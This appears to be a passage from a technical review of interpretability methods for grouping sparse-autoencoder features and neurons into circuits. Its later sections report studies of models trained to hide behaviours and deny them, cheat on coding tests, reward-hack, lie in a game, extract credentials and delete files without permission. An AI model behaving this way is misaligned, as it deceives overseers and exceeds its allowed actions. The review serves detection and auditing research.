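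Ablating most of these groups hardly changed the output, but for a typical prompt, two or three had a much larger effect. Deng and colleagues chose among the influential groups by hand, partly based on how each ablation changed the answer. In the translation and verb tasks, they merged several groups into one.

To steer the model, they ablated the group of features for a concept or relation in the prompt and raised the features of another group to a set fraction of their maximum strength. They changed the concept (China to Nigeria), the relation (capital to currency) or both, and counted a success when the model's answer matched the amplified features.

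| Task | Concept | Relation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital, currency and language of 10 countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| 11 English words in Spanish, French and German | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Five changes to 8 verbs, such as past tense | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The steering prompts were direct questions without examples, so the groups worked outside the format that had produced them. The country results also held in the larger Gemma 2 9B, at 93%, 97% and 92%. But Deng and colleagues picked the steering strengths that gave the best results on these same trials, and doubling the strength for country concepts lowered success from 96% to 54%.

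On the verb task, steering towards a synonym, an antonym or the past tense never worked, while steering towards a verb's first letter worked 81% of the time. Deng and colleagues suggest that their feature groups mainly promote particular tokens, such as Spanish words or the names of currencies. No fixed set of tokens counts as antonyms, because the right antonym depends on the verb.

The verb groups were also less specific. Ablating them lowered accuracy on country facts to 73% and on translation to 64%, whereas ablating the country groups left accuracy on the verb task at 100% and on translation at 93%.

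### One signal or several features?

A group that spans many layers may be a single signal that stays in the residual stream. If the SAE at each layer has its own feature for "China", these features will activate together and form one long chain, even though the model computed the information only once.

Deng and colleagues measured correlation in a way that makes such chains easy to find. The prompt about China's capital has only about 32 tokens. Two features that fire on "China" and nowhere else in the prompt have a correlation of exactly 1, however differently they behave in other texts. If one of them also fired equally strongly on a second token, the correlation would drop to about 0.70, well below the threshold. A group therefore consists mostly of features that fire on the same few tokens, linked from layer to layer. Eight of the ten country groups began in the first layer, and the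 China group ran through nearly all the layers.

Deng and colleagues argue that the model spreads each concept over many features, because steering with the single most influential feature worked less well than steering with a whole group. On country facts, the single feature succeeded 83%, 83% and 75% of the time, compared with 96%, 93% and 90% for whole groups. But a group acts at many layers and a single feature at only one, so the group's advantage could come from pushing the same signal repeatedly. Adding the single feature's direction at every layer the group covers would be a fairer comparison.

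A signal carried in the residual stream can activate transcoder features at every layer, but ablating those features removes only what each MLP adds, not the sum already accumulated there. When Deng and colleagues repeated the steering between translation languages with transcoders, success fell from 98% to 27%. For some prompts, they could ablate nearly all of the most active features without changing the answer.

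One would expect this if the SAE groups owed much of their power to carried signals. But the two experiments also differ in other ways. The transcoder version used a lower correlation threshold of 0.7 and covered only seven of the eleven words, and Deng and colleagues attribute part of the failure to information the transcoders did not capture.

Whether a group of features is one signal or several makes little difference for steering but matters a great deal for circuit discovery, because ten copies of one feature are a single step in a circuit.

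### Features that stay active throughout a task

Testing co-active features from a single layer avoids the problem of carried copies. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, using three SAE designs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The tasks were to copy a word from earlier in the prompt, look up a label, apply a rule stated in invented words, and translate a word. For each task, they selected every feature that was active on the last token of at least 90% of the prompts and was consistently active across different kinds of prompt. Any two such features therefore fire together on at least 80% of the prompts.

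This gave groups of 4 to 78 features. Hoang and colleagues ablated each group on prompts the model had answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100%.

| Accuracy after ablating the group | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 95.7% | 65.1% | 64.3% |
| Label lookup | 76.5% | 18.4% | 19.9% |
| Invented rules | 71.3% | 47.1% | 17.9% |
| Translation | 89.9% | 72.9% | 66.0% |

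For comparison, they ablated 20 random groups for each case, matched for size and made up of features with similar firing rates and strengths. Average accuracy then stayed between 92% and 99%. In all 12 cases, the features that fired consistently throughout the task mattered more than the randomly chosen ones.

This is good evidence that co-active features can contribute to the same behaviour, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the SAE. It also doesn't show how the features in a group combine. Hoang and colleagues point out that some of the selected features may be unnecessary, and one or two strong features could account for most of a group's effect.

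### Neurons that are influential together

Co-activation does not measure whether a unit affects the model's output. An alternative, which could be called co-attribution, is to group units that are influential at the same time. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) grouped the MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B this way, using ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text.

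They began by scoring every neuron at the last token of each prompt. If $h$ is the neuron's activation and $p(\hat{y})$ the probability of the model's top prediction, the score is

$$a = \left| h \, \frac{\partial \log p(\hat{y})}{\partial h} \right|.$$

This attribution score is the activation multiplied by the slope. A neuron scores high only if it is active and the prediction is sensitive to it, so neurons that score high together are also active together. As a check, Shilov and colleagues compared the top 40 neurons in one layer with neurons that earlier work had linked to arithmetic. The top 40 included 61% of the known neurons for plain addition and 93% for questions about weekdays.

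For each prompt, Shilov and colleagues kept the five highest-scoring neurons in every layer up to layer 29 and counted how often each pair appeared on the same list. Frequent neurons often coincide by chance, so they converted the counts to z-scores, which measure how far a count exceeds the number expected by chance, in units of its typical random variation. They linked pairs with a z-score of at least 8. If two neurons each make the list on 10,000 of the ten million prompts, the number of shared prompts expected by chance is 10, so 50 shared prompts give a z-score of about 13. If each makes the list on a million prompts, the expected number is 100,000, and the same surplus of 40 gives a z-score of only about 0.1.

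They then divided this network into groups with the Leiden algorithm, which looks for sets of nodes with many strong links to one another. They ran it at six settings, from coarse to fine, and pooled the results. They set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which were among the most influential on more than a fifth of prompts, and discarded groups with more than 128 neurons.

The groups then had to pass three tests on new prompts. Shilov and colleagues measured changes in the model's predicted probabilities using KL divergence, which is 0 when the probabilities stay the same.

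- Removing the group must change the prediction substantially (a divergence of at least 0.7).
- Removing all the MLP neurons in the same layers, apart from the always-on ones, must also change it by at least 0.7. Otherwise those layers would not matter for the prompt.
- Keeping only the group and the always-on neurons in those layers must nearly preserve the prediction (a divergence of at most 0.2).

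On 10.3% of held-out prompts, at least one group passed all three tests for at least one layer. On 3.3%, a single group passed for twelve or more layers at once. The groups included one for closing parentheses, one for choosing between "is" and "are" after "there", and one for multiplication. No group passed on the remaining 89.7% of prompts, either because the computation involves too many neurons or because the method missed it.

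### Six neurons for the word after "an"

One group of six neurons, each in a different layer between layers 2 and 14, makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model normally predicts "essential", but without these neurons it predicts "crucial".

Shilov and colleagues tested this group of six neurons on 8,000 prompts ending in "an". Removing them gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons usually changed almost nothing. Keeping only these six and four always-on neurons, out of the 86,016 in those layers, gave a median divergence of 0.053.

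They then examined how the neurons combine. On 100 prompts, they removed the other MLP neurons in the six layers and tried all 64 subsets of the group.

| Neurons kept | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Only the layer-14 neuron | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

None of the six neurons is individually necessary. The layer-14 neuron alone produces most of the effect, but the others compensate almost fully when it is removed. An investigator who ablated neurons one at a time would therefore have discarded all six. Other groups are less redundant. In a group that copies names from earlier in the prompt, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

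### Activation compared with attribution

Shilov and colleagues also ran their method with other ways of scoring neurons, which gives the most direct comparison of co-activation with co-attribution. Each version used one million prompts to find groups and the same 852,263 prompts to test them. The table shows the share of prompts that the first 10,000 groups explained.

| Neurons selected by | Prompts explained |
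|---|---|
| Activation times slope | 9.94% |
| Slope alone | 6.31% |
| Activation alone (three versions) | 2.53% to 2.74% |
| Activation times slope, with group members shuffled | 2.91% |

Grouping neurons that were influential together explained more than three times as many prompts as grouping neurons that were active together. Activation still helps, since multiplying the slope by activation raised the share of prompts explained from 6.31% to 9.94%.

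The activation groups did slightly worse than the shuffled ones, but this doesn't mean that co-activation is no better than chance. Shilov and colleagues made the shuffled groups by exchanging neurons within each layer between attribution groups that had explained at least one prompt, so the shuffled groups still consisted of neurons from successful groups. The activation version selected its own neurons, and many neurons with high activations may have little influence on the prediction.

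The gap between 9.94% and 2.91% shows the value of co-attribution grouping, because the neurons are the same in both cases. The gap between 9.94% and the activation scores reflects both which neurons were chosen and how they were grouped. Selecting neurons by attribution and then grouping them by co-activation would separate these two effects.

The result may also not carry over to SAE features, for which co-activation could work better than it did here. An SAE feature is inactive on most tokens, so its firing is informative. A neuron in Llama has some activation on almost every token, and the five neurons with the largest activations in a layer may be much the same from prompt to prompt.

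Using attribution to help select SAE features has worked better in at least one case, although that case started from proximity rather than co-activation. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines the direction of a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a property of a statement from the model's activations. Removing the whole direction changed the model's response to 18.1% of statements. Ablating the 16 SAE features closest to the direction changed the response to 6.8% of statements. Ablating 16 features that were both close to the direction and had a strong estimated influence on the output raised this to 12.1%, compared with 0.7% for random features.

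### Why co-active features may not work together

Two features may fire together because they have a common cause. On the token "China", one feature might respond to names of countries and another to words associated with Asia. Deng and colleagues' method would put both in the same group, but the model might need only one of them to answer a question about China's capital. Ablating the whole group would change the answer and make the other feature appear to contribute when it did not.

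A shared topic has a similar effect over longer stretches of text, as in the broad lobe for code and mathematics. To group features at this scale, *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) records whether each SAE feature fired anywhere in a text sample. It then measures the mutual information of each pair, which is how much knowing whether one feature fired tells you about whether the other did. Running the Leiden algorithm on the top 1% of pairs gave 814 clusters, which the researchers used to organise an analysis of training data.

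Shared topics are useful for that purpose, but they don't identify circuits. Mutual information can also be high for features that never fire together. If one feature fires on half the samples and another fires on the other half, their mutual information is as high as that of two identical features.

A signal passed from layer to layer is harder to recognise because ablation confirms that the features are connected. If A passes its signal to B, removing A switches B off. Comparing single and joint ablations can help. In this table of invented cases, A is in an earlier layer than B, and the last three columns show how far the output score falls.

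| Relation between A and B | B after removing A | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause, and the model uses only A | Unchanged | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| A affects the output only through B | Stops firing | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Separate contributions | Unchanged | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Each can replace the other | Unchanged | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.0 |

The second row fits whether B copies A or uses A's information to compute something new. If B is a copy, it should have nearly the same direction as A and respond to little besides A.

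### Links inferred from activations alone

More careful statistics can remove some of these misleading links. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, developed a method called CircuitLasso, which predicts the features of one layer from all the features of an earlier layer at once. If $Z_i$ and $Z_j$ hold the feature strengths at the two layers, it finds the weights $A$ that minimise

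$$\lVert Z_j - A^\top Z_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert A \rVert_1.$$

The second term penalises the total size of the weights, so most become zero. Each remaining weight is a link. A feature that merely correlates with a true source should drop out, because the true source already explains the later feature.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on 17 small transformers with known circuits, using the models' own components instead of SAE features. The method averaged 3.16 errors per circuit, compared with 2.98 for the best gradient-based method, and took a third of the time. About four-fifths of its errors were missing links. These results suggest that activations alone can give a good first draft of a circuit, at least in small models.

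When Yin and colleagues applied the method to SAE features in GPT-2 small, it also produced links they consider spurious. They recorded activations on 8,551 short sentences from linguistics publications. One link joined a layer-11 feature for hunger and thirst to a layer-12 feature for words ending in "-self". They attribute this link to the two ideas often appearing in the same sentences. Including the other features in the regression did not remove it, perhaps because no SAE feature captured what the two had in common.

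The "-self" feature is also an example of a signal passed from layer to layer. Yin and colleagues traced the same concept through one feature in each layer from 8 to 12. Counting these five features as separate parts of a circuit would exaggerate the circuit's complexity.

They describe some other links as causal because one concept causes the other in the world. For instance, a link from "hunger" to "eat" counts as cause and effect, while one from "eat" to "hunger" seems to run backwards. But the order of events in the world does not determine the order of computation in a model. GPT-2 could well use the word "eat" to predict that the text will mention hunger. Only an intervention on the earlier feature can show whether either link is real.

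### Members that co-activation misses

Redundant units may never fire together. Suppose unit A fires on half the prompts and unit B on the other half, and a behaviour depends on whichever is active. Their Jaccard similarity is 0, but removing both would disrupt the behaviour on every prompt. Feature absorption produces such pairs. For example, a feature for the word "short" may fire in place of the general feature for words starting with S. Other units become active only after something else has been removed, so they don't appear in activations recorded without an intervention.

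Attribution can miss redundant units too. If five neurons can make up for the loss of a sixth, slightly weakening the sixth barely changes the output, so its slope is small. Shilov and colleagues may have partly avoided this by taking the top five neurons in every layer instead of requiring a minimum score.

Both methods also miss links between units at different token positions. In "2+5=", some neurons may read the numbers where they appear, while others add them at the equals sign. Shilov and colleagues looked only at the last token, so they could not have found the earlier neurons. Deng and colleagues covered the whole prompt but compared features on the same tokens. When attention moves information from "China" to the end of the prompt, their method cannot link the features at the two positions.

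Counting features as co-active whenever they fire in the same prompt would include both places, but, like the 256-token blocks, it would pair almost every feature with every other.

### Grouping features by what they do

A researcher can group features by their effects rather than by when they fire. For one prompt, the links in an attribution graph estimate how strongly each feature influences later features and the output. For example, the model should complete the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The numbers below are invented.

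| Feature | Effect on a "say a capital" feature | Effect on "Austin" |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, first feature | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Texas, second feature | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Capital cities | 2.0 | 0.5 |

The rows of the two Texas features have a cosine of exactly 1, so they would form a group. The rows of the first Texas feature and the capital cities feature have a cosine of only 0.34, although the model can't produce "Austin" without both features. Grouping by effect therefore finds features that do the same job, which make up one step of a circuit. The links between groups show how the steps fit together.

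Researchers usually form such groups, or "supernodes", by hand, and mostly by meaning. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, automated the process. They describe each feature by the tokens on which it fires most strongly, weighted by strength, and represent each of those tokens by the model's activations at every layer. The distance between two features is the least costly way of turning one set of weighted tokens into the other:

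$$D(i,j) = \min_{\pi} \sum_{p,q} \pi_{pq}\, C_{pq}.$$

Here $C_{pq}$ is the distance between token $p$ of one feature and token $q$ of the other, and $\pi_{pq}$ is the amount of weight moved between them. Suppose feature A fires equally on tokens 1 and 2, and feature B on tokens 3 and 4. If tokens 1 and 3 are 0.1 apart, tokens 2 and 4 are 0.1 apart, and the other distances are 0.9, then the distance between the features is only 0.1, even though they never fire together.

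This resembles the second-order co-occurrence of coffee and tea. The method groups nodes that attribution has already selected for a circuit, but it does not compare their effects.

Cao and colleagues tested whether the groups make sense to a reader. A language model described what half of a group's features have in common, then tried to pick out the other half from a mixture. The table gives the model's accuracy for circuits of 50 features in 5 groups and 200 features in 20 groups.

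| Grouping by | Gemma-2-2B, 50 | GPT-2 small, 50 | Gemma-2-2B, 200 | GPT-2 small, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar contexts | 60% | 69% | 64% | 74% |
| Decoder cosine | 52% | 69% | 55% | 72% |
| Decoder distance | 55% | 56% | 62% | 72% |
| Attribution between features | 50% | 64% | 53% | 65% |

Grouping features by similar contexts gave the clearest groups for Gemma, but had a smaller advantage or none for GPT-2. Grouping by attribution did worst in three of the four settings. This is unsurprising because a feature often influences another with a different meaning, as "Texas" influences "Austin". The test favors groups that are easy to describe, and it would still take an ablation to show that the members of a group do the same job.

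Grouping features by measured effect is also difficult because one feature can have different effects in different contexts. Hoang and colleagues studied this with Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis, which examines one feature at a time and does not form groups. For each context where the feature is active, they remove it from the SAE's reconstruction and record the change in the model's scores for every possible next token. They compare the directions of these changes across up to 64 contexts. An average cosine near 1 means that removing the feature changes the scores in nearly the same direction across contexts.

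Features very rarely had a single consistent direction of effect. Only three of 239 selections of features for copying, lookup, rules and translation did. Among features linked to the countries of cities, 25 of the 10,632 with enough data did. Between 14% and 36% of these country features, depending on the SAE, had effects that varied along a few directions, but the method found no simple pattern in most features.

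A feature that helps to copy a word makes "apple" more likely in one prompt and "car" more likely in another, so its effects point in different directions even though it does the same job in both. This could explain why Deng and colleagues could not steer the model towards antonyms by amplifying a fixed group of features.

Averaging a feature's effects across prompts can hide what it does. For example, two copying features could have identical effects on any given prompt, yet their average effects could be at right angles if a researcher measured one on prompts about eight words and the other on prompts about eight different words. Comparing features prompt by prompt would put these two in the same group, but it requires a separate ablation for every feature on every prompt.

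## Refusal, deception and hidden goals: what grouping methods find and miss

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to give only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic, to behave normally with everyone else, and not to admit this when asked. To do so, the model has to identify who the user is, carry that information to the point where the user asks for an opinion, and choose praise over criticism. These steps probably happen at different layers, and the tokens involved may be hundreds of words apart. There is no reason to expect a feature for "the user works at Anthropic" to point in the same direction as a feature for praise, and the two may never fire on the same token.

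Refusing a request or lying about a fact plausibly involves a similar sequence. If so, the circuits that matter most for safety are hard to find with either proximity or same-token co-activation. For example, a proximity search starting from the "works at Anthropic" feature would tend to collect features for other employers, while a co-activation search would collect whatever else the model represents on the word "Anthropic".

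The argument is weaker for goals than for the other steps. If a feature for a goal or a character stays active throughout a response, it fires on the same tokens as the features that determine each word.

### Refusal directions at right angles

Two directions can be at right angles and still affect each other. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues showed this in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), using pairs of directions that both control whether a model refuses. They took the first direction in each pair from an existing method, which compares a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. They found the second by optimisation, constraining its cosine with the first to be zero.

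At the layer where an investigator removes a direction, a right angle does guarantee independence. If $v$ and $r$ are unit vectors at right angles and $x$ is the activation, then

$$r \cdot \big(x - (v \cdot x)\,v\big) = r \cdot x,$$

so removing $v$ leaves the reading of $r$ unchanged. The guarantee ends at the next layer. Suppose the activation has a strength of 2 along $v$ and 1 along $r$, and the next layer adds half of $v$'s strength along $r$. Normally $r$ ends up with a strength of 2. If the investigator has already removed $v$, the layer adds nothing and $r$ stays at 1.

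Wollschläger and colleagues looked for this effect on 128 harmful instructions. They recorded the cosine between each direction and the last-token activation at every layer, first in a normal run and then with the other direction removed. Removing either direction weakened the other in later layers.

Removing a direction $v$ also shortens the activation. If the activation has a cosine of 0.3 with $v$, this shortening increases the size of its cosine with any direction at right angles to $v$ by about 5%, so the shortening can't explain why the cosines fell.

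Wollschläger and colleagues therefore propose a stricter criterion than a right angle. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are representationally independent if removing either one leaves the other's cosine with the activation unchanged at every layer $l$ in the chosen set:

$$\cos\big(x^{(l)}, \lambda\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{-\mu}, \lambda\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\big(x^{(l)}, \mu\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{-\lambda}, \mu\big).$$

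Here $x^{(l)}_{-\mu}$ is the activation at layer $l$ when $\mu$ has been absent from the start. When they added a penalty for violating this condition to their search, they found a refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B that met it closely. This new direction and the original one barely affected each other.

A cosine similarity of zero doesn't show that two directions belong to separate circuits. An investigator who searched only near the first refusal direction would miss the second, although both control refusal. Droste and colleagues also found many strong effects between features with low cosine similarity when they ablated SAE features.

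Even representationally independent directions may form a causal group, because they can contribute to the same output. Wollschläger and colleagues also note that they optimised all their directions towards the same target responses, which may limit how distinct the mechanisms are. The experiment shows that orthogonal directions can interact, but it doesn't measure how often orthogonal SAE features do, because the directions it tested are not SAE features.

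### Features labelled "deception"

Researchers often have a language model write a short label for each feature, based on the text that makes it fire. An investigator can then search the labels for features related to lying. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether features found this way fire when a model lies.

One study adapted a party game in which one player secretly leads a hostile faction. The prompt gives the model this role and an invented record of the earlier rounds. The other players then demand to know which side it is on, and an honest answer would probably lose the game. All 38 models gave a false answer at least once, although some had as few as two trials.

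DeLeeuw and colleagues then examined public SAEs for Gemma models. Features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" did not fire in most of the examples. Of the features the researchers expected to fire, only one, for secrecy in interactions, did so reliably.

They also steered Llama 3.3 70B with more than 100 features related to deception, but the model still lied about its faction whether they turned the features up or down. The method itself could work, since steering a banana feature in the same way stopped the model from mentioning bananas.

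Several kinds of failure could produce these results.

| What failed | What an investigator would face |
|---|---|
| The label | A feature contributes to the lie, but its label describes something else |
| The dictionary | No single feature in the SAE captures what drives the lie |
| The grouping | The investigator has one relevant feature, but co-activation or proximity does not lead to the others |

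Faulty labels, a faulty dictionary or both could explain the results. DeLeeuw and colleagues did not group features, so their study is not evidence against grouping by co-activation or proximity. The labels are an obvious possible cause because they describe the text that makes a feature fire. A feature that fires on stories about liars may reasonably be labelled "deception", but the model may not use that feature when it makes a false statement itself.

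Starting from a feature with a misleading label can produce the wrong group. If a "deception" feature never fires during lies, it cannot co-activate with other features during them. Its nearest neighbours by cosine similarity may be other features for stories about betrayal.

In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues ignored the labels. They gave a model 149 prompts that offered a chance to trade on inside information, then ranked SAE features by how much their average activation differed between responses where it traded and responses where it refused. The two kinds of response formed separate clusters in plots of the activations. But the top features were for subjects like securities regulation and financial transactions. The wording of the prompts could explain part of the separation, and a model can make an illegal trade without lying about it.

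*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) offers a better check on the dictionary. It compares deception classifiers that use Gemma-2-27B's activations with ones that use SAE features from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. On most datasets, the SAE features did as well or slightly worse. The SAE had therefore kept most of the relevant information, even if no single feature carried a useful label. But the model and the lies differed from those in the party game, and a classifier can succeed with information that the model itself never uses.

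### Persona features in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found features that control a harmful behaviour, and they did not rely on labels to select them. They studied models that become malicious in general after further training on a narrow set of bad examples. For instance, after GPT-4o was trained on incorrect car maintenance advice, it suggested a bank robbery when asked for quick ways to make money.

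They used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. The search had four steps:

1. They ran the original and retrained models on 44 questions that tend to bring out the behaviour, and averaged each feature's strength over the tokens.
2. They ranked the features by how much their average strength had increased, using nine misaligned models, and kept the top 1,000.
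3. They steered the original model with each of these and selected the ten that produced the most malicious answers while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less.
4. They steered the misaligned models away from each of the ten, which reduced the malicious answers.

They interpreted the ten features only afterwards, using the text that activated each most strongly. The most influential one fired on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others responded to sarcasm.

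Wang and colleagues looked for features that became more active on chosen prompts after training, then used steering to identify which of them could change the behaviour. They did not group features by co-activation, and they used proximity only afterwards, to check whether the ten features were duplicates. The ten were closer to one another than random features are, and the closest were four related to sarcasm.

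A proximity search starting from one sarcasm feature might therefore have found some of the others, but not necessarily quickly. In a dictionary of 2.1 million features, hundreds of unrelated ones could be closer, and Wang and colleagues did not report where the ten ranked among one another's neighbours.

The features also had different effects. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while steering with a satire feature could produce factual errors. Wang and colleagues steered with one feature at a time, so their experiments show that each feature can cause misbehaviour but not how the features combine. The researchers suggest that circuit-level work may be needed to explain this.

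Many of the ten fire across long stretches of a document, which supports the exception for goals and characters. A persona feature can be active on the same tokens as the features that determine the words, so co-activation could link them. But the persona feature would also be active alongside almost every other feature in the response.

A follow-up, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), also ranks features by how much their activity changes. It takes the 200 features with the largest increases and the 200 with the largest decreases in each training domain, then selects among them by hand, favouring those whose written explanations mention things like jailbreaks, toxic content or manipulative language. This brings back the problem with labels, because a feature with a misleading explanation could be excluded before anyone steers with it.

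### Features that fire during a transgression

Ranking features by how much their activity changes may work less well after longer and more varied training. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports no clear correlation between the effects of steering with SAE features and how much their activity shifted during post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. The effects of individual features also often changed during this stage. Wang and colleagues had an easier case because their retraining was brief and narrow, and they already knew what behaviour to look for.

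Anthropic also used SAE features to monitor the model during training. It began with a list of concepts, including deception and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). For each concept, an automated pipeline built pairs of contrasting examples to identify the relevant features. Anthropic then flagged transcripts in which one of these features was more active than in 99% of a comparison set. In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature fired while the model searched the file system for the grading criteria.

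In some of the flagged transcripts, the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it, and the pipeline had to filter these out. Choosing features with contrasting examples had not been enough to separate discussing a transgression from committing one.

A feature that fires during a real transgression may not encourage it. In one session, Mythos Preview lacked the credentials to sign its code and tried to extract them from another program's memory. A feature for unsafe and risky code fired repeatedly during the attempt. An investigator might infer from this timing that the feature promoted the attempt.

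When Anthropic's researchers used steering to weaken the feature, the model stopped looking for credentials and tried to complete the task by ordinary means. When they strengthened it, the model also searched less, but because it refused to continue. In some other settings, moderate strengthening increased the misbehaviour, and refusals replaced it only at higher strengths.

Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and a negative judgement of it. To support this, the researchers compared the feature with directions they had found for different emotions. The ten most similar directions were all for negative, intense emotions, such as "disgusted" and "enraged", though the highest cosines were only 0.13, an angle of about 83 degrees. This similarity is a clue to what the feature represents, but the evidence for its effect on behaviour comes from steering.

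In the same investigation, activity did match causal effect for the emotion directions. Directions for positive emotions such as "peaceful" were more active before destructive actions, like deleting files without permission, than before harmless ones. Strengthening these directions made destructive actions more common.

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that interpretability analyses of Claude Mythos 5 indicated that the model was aware some reckless actions were transgressive while it was taking them. As the risky-code feature shows, such a finding is ambiguous because a representation of wrongdoing could encourage the action, restrain it or have no effect on it.

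In its February 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic described experiments with attribution graphs as well as SAE features. For the white-box review in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic instead used a network that turns the activation at a token into a written description. In one example, the model generated a claim that a game strategy had won in its test runs, although it had no way to run code. The descriptions indicated that the model was making up the runs.

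This method doesn't require investigators to group features. But a written description is still a kind of label, so they would still have to intervene on the activation to show that it causes the behaviour. Anthropic also applied the method to transcripts that its behavioural monitoring had already flagged, so the method wasn't what first detected the behaviour.

### Auditing models with hidden behaviours

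In an auditing game, investigators try to find a behaviour that others have deliberately trained into a model. Sheshadri and colleagues recount that Anthropic ran one in 2025 with four human teams, and that three of them found the hidden objective, which involved reward hacking. A team succeeds by naming the objective, so its success doesn't show which features cause the behaviour. Success also depends on both the team's skill and its tools, so it is hard to tell how much any one tool contributed.

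AuditBench makes that comparison easier. It includes 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and further trained not to confess it. An AI agent questions each model, using at most one additional tool at a time, and then submits ten guesses about the behaviour. With chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which has another model write many different texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. SAE features gave little benefit on any type of target.

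The SAE tool relied on a form of grouping. It recorded the 50 most active features at each token of 50 generic prompts, and a language model then discarded the tokens whose features had no common theme. This filter removes noise but favours features with similar meanings. If features for "works at Anthropic", "asks for feedback" and "praise" fired on the same token, the filter might discard that token because the features seem unrelated.

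SAE features did help the agent identify one model's bias, a scepticism of AI regulation that appears when the model discusses specific legislation. The agent succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with the SAE tool, and 14 or 15 with each of three other tools. Features related to AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy, and the model's answers, rather than an intervention on the features, confirmed the bias.

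Finding a relevant feature did not always lead the agent to the hidden behaviour. Another model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers that the tests expected. The SAE tool found a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

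None of the tools that examine activations helped with the model that praises Anthropic researchers. The 50 prompts were generic, so they were unlikely to include the trigger. If one prompt in 1,000 came from someone who claimed to work at Anthropic, a set of 50 would have a 5% chance of containing one.

### Behaviours that are too rare to count

Using many more prompts may not solve this problem. Suppose an investigator searches ten million prompts, as many as Shilov and colleagues used for their neuron groups, and links two features only if they fire together on at least five. If the features fire together only during a hidden behaviour, the search will miss the link when fewer than five of the prompts trigger that behaviour.

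| How often the behaviour occurs | Expected occurrences | Chance of at least five |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 million prompts | 1 | 0.4% |
| Once in 2 million | 5 | 56% |
| Once in 1 million | 10 | 97% |

The search would almost certainly miss the link for a behaviour that occurs once in ten million prompts. To have a 95% chance of finding the link, the search would need about 92 million prompts.

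Lowering the minimum to one would create a different problem, because a single coincidence could then pass almost any statistical threshold. If two features each fire on only one prompt in the set, and it is the same prompt, the number of shared prompts expected by chance is one in ten million, which gives a z-score of about 3,000. Every other pair of features that fire only on that prompt would get the same score, whether or not they contribute to the behaviour.

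A hidden behaviour can also combine common features in an unusual way. If a feature for Anthropic and a feature for praise each fire on one prompt in 1,000, both will fire by chance on about ten of the ten million prompts. One instance of the hidden behaviour raises the count to 11, which is well within normal variation, so even the right pair would not stand out.

Targeted prompts are an obvious way to get more examples of a rare behaviour. If an investigator suspects a behaviour and can write prompts that elicit it once in 100 attempts, 1,000 of them will yield about 10 examples, as many as ten million prompts would at a rate of one in a million. Wang and colleagues relied on the same advantage in the persona study, where they had 44 questions already known to reveal the problem.

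But targeted prompts require some idea of the trigger. In AuditBench, the agent discovered the bias towards Anthropic researchers with a tool that makes the target model write the user's side of a conversation. The target produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the target treated people from different companies. The agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. An investigator could then have used the trigger found in the model's outputs to look for features.

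Such clues are not always available. The models that were hardest to audit had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had been trained more strongly not to confess. On these models, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Comparing a model before and after training can also help when the trigger is unknown. Wang and colleagues repeated their ranking with examples from the training data instead of the 44 questions. The four most important persona features still ranked between 45th and 73rd out of 2.1 million, although two of the ten fell outside the top 1,000. In a related test, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, before the model gave any malicious answers in the evaluation.

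This could provide an early warning, but the investigator needs the earlier version of the model and the relevant training data. Identifying which features cause the behaviour still requires prompts that bring it out, and Wang and colleagues did not know how their method would perform without such prompts.

### From inference to a direct test

None of these safety studies grouped features by co-activation or proximity and then showed that the grouping led to the wrong circuit. The closest case is Anthropic's risky-code feature, whose activity during a transgression poorly predicted its effect, but that case is about how a feature relates to a behaviour, not to another feature. For now, the claim that either kind of grouping would mislead a safety investigation is an inference from experiments on other questions.

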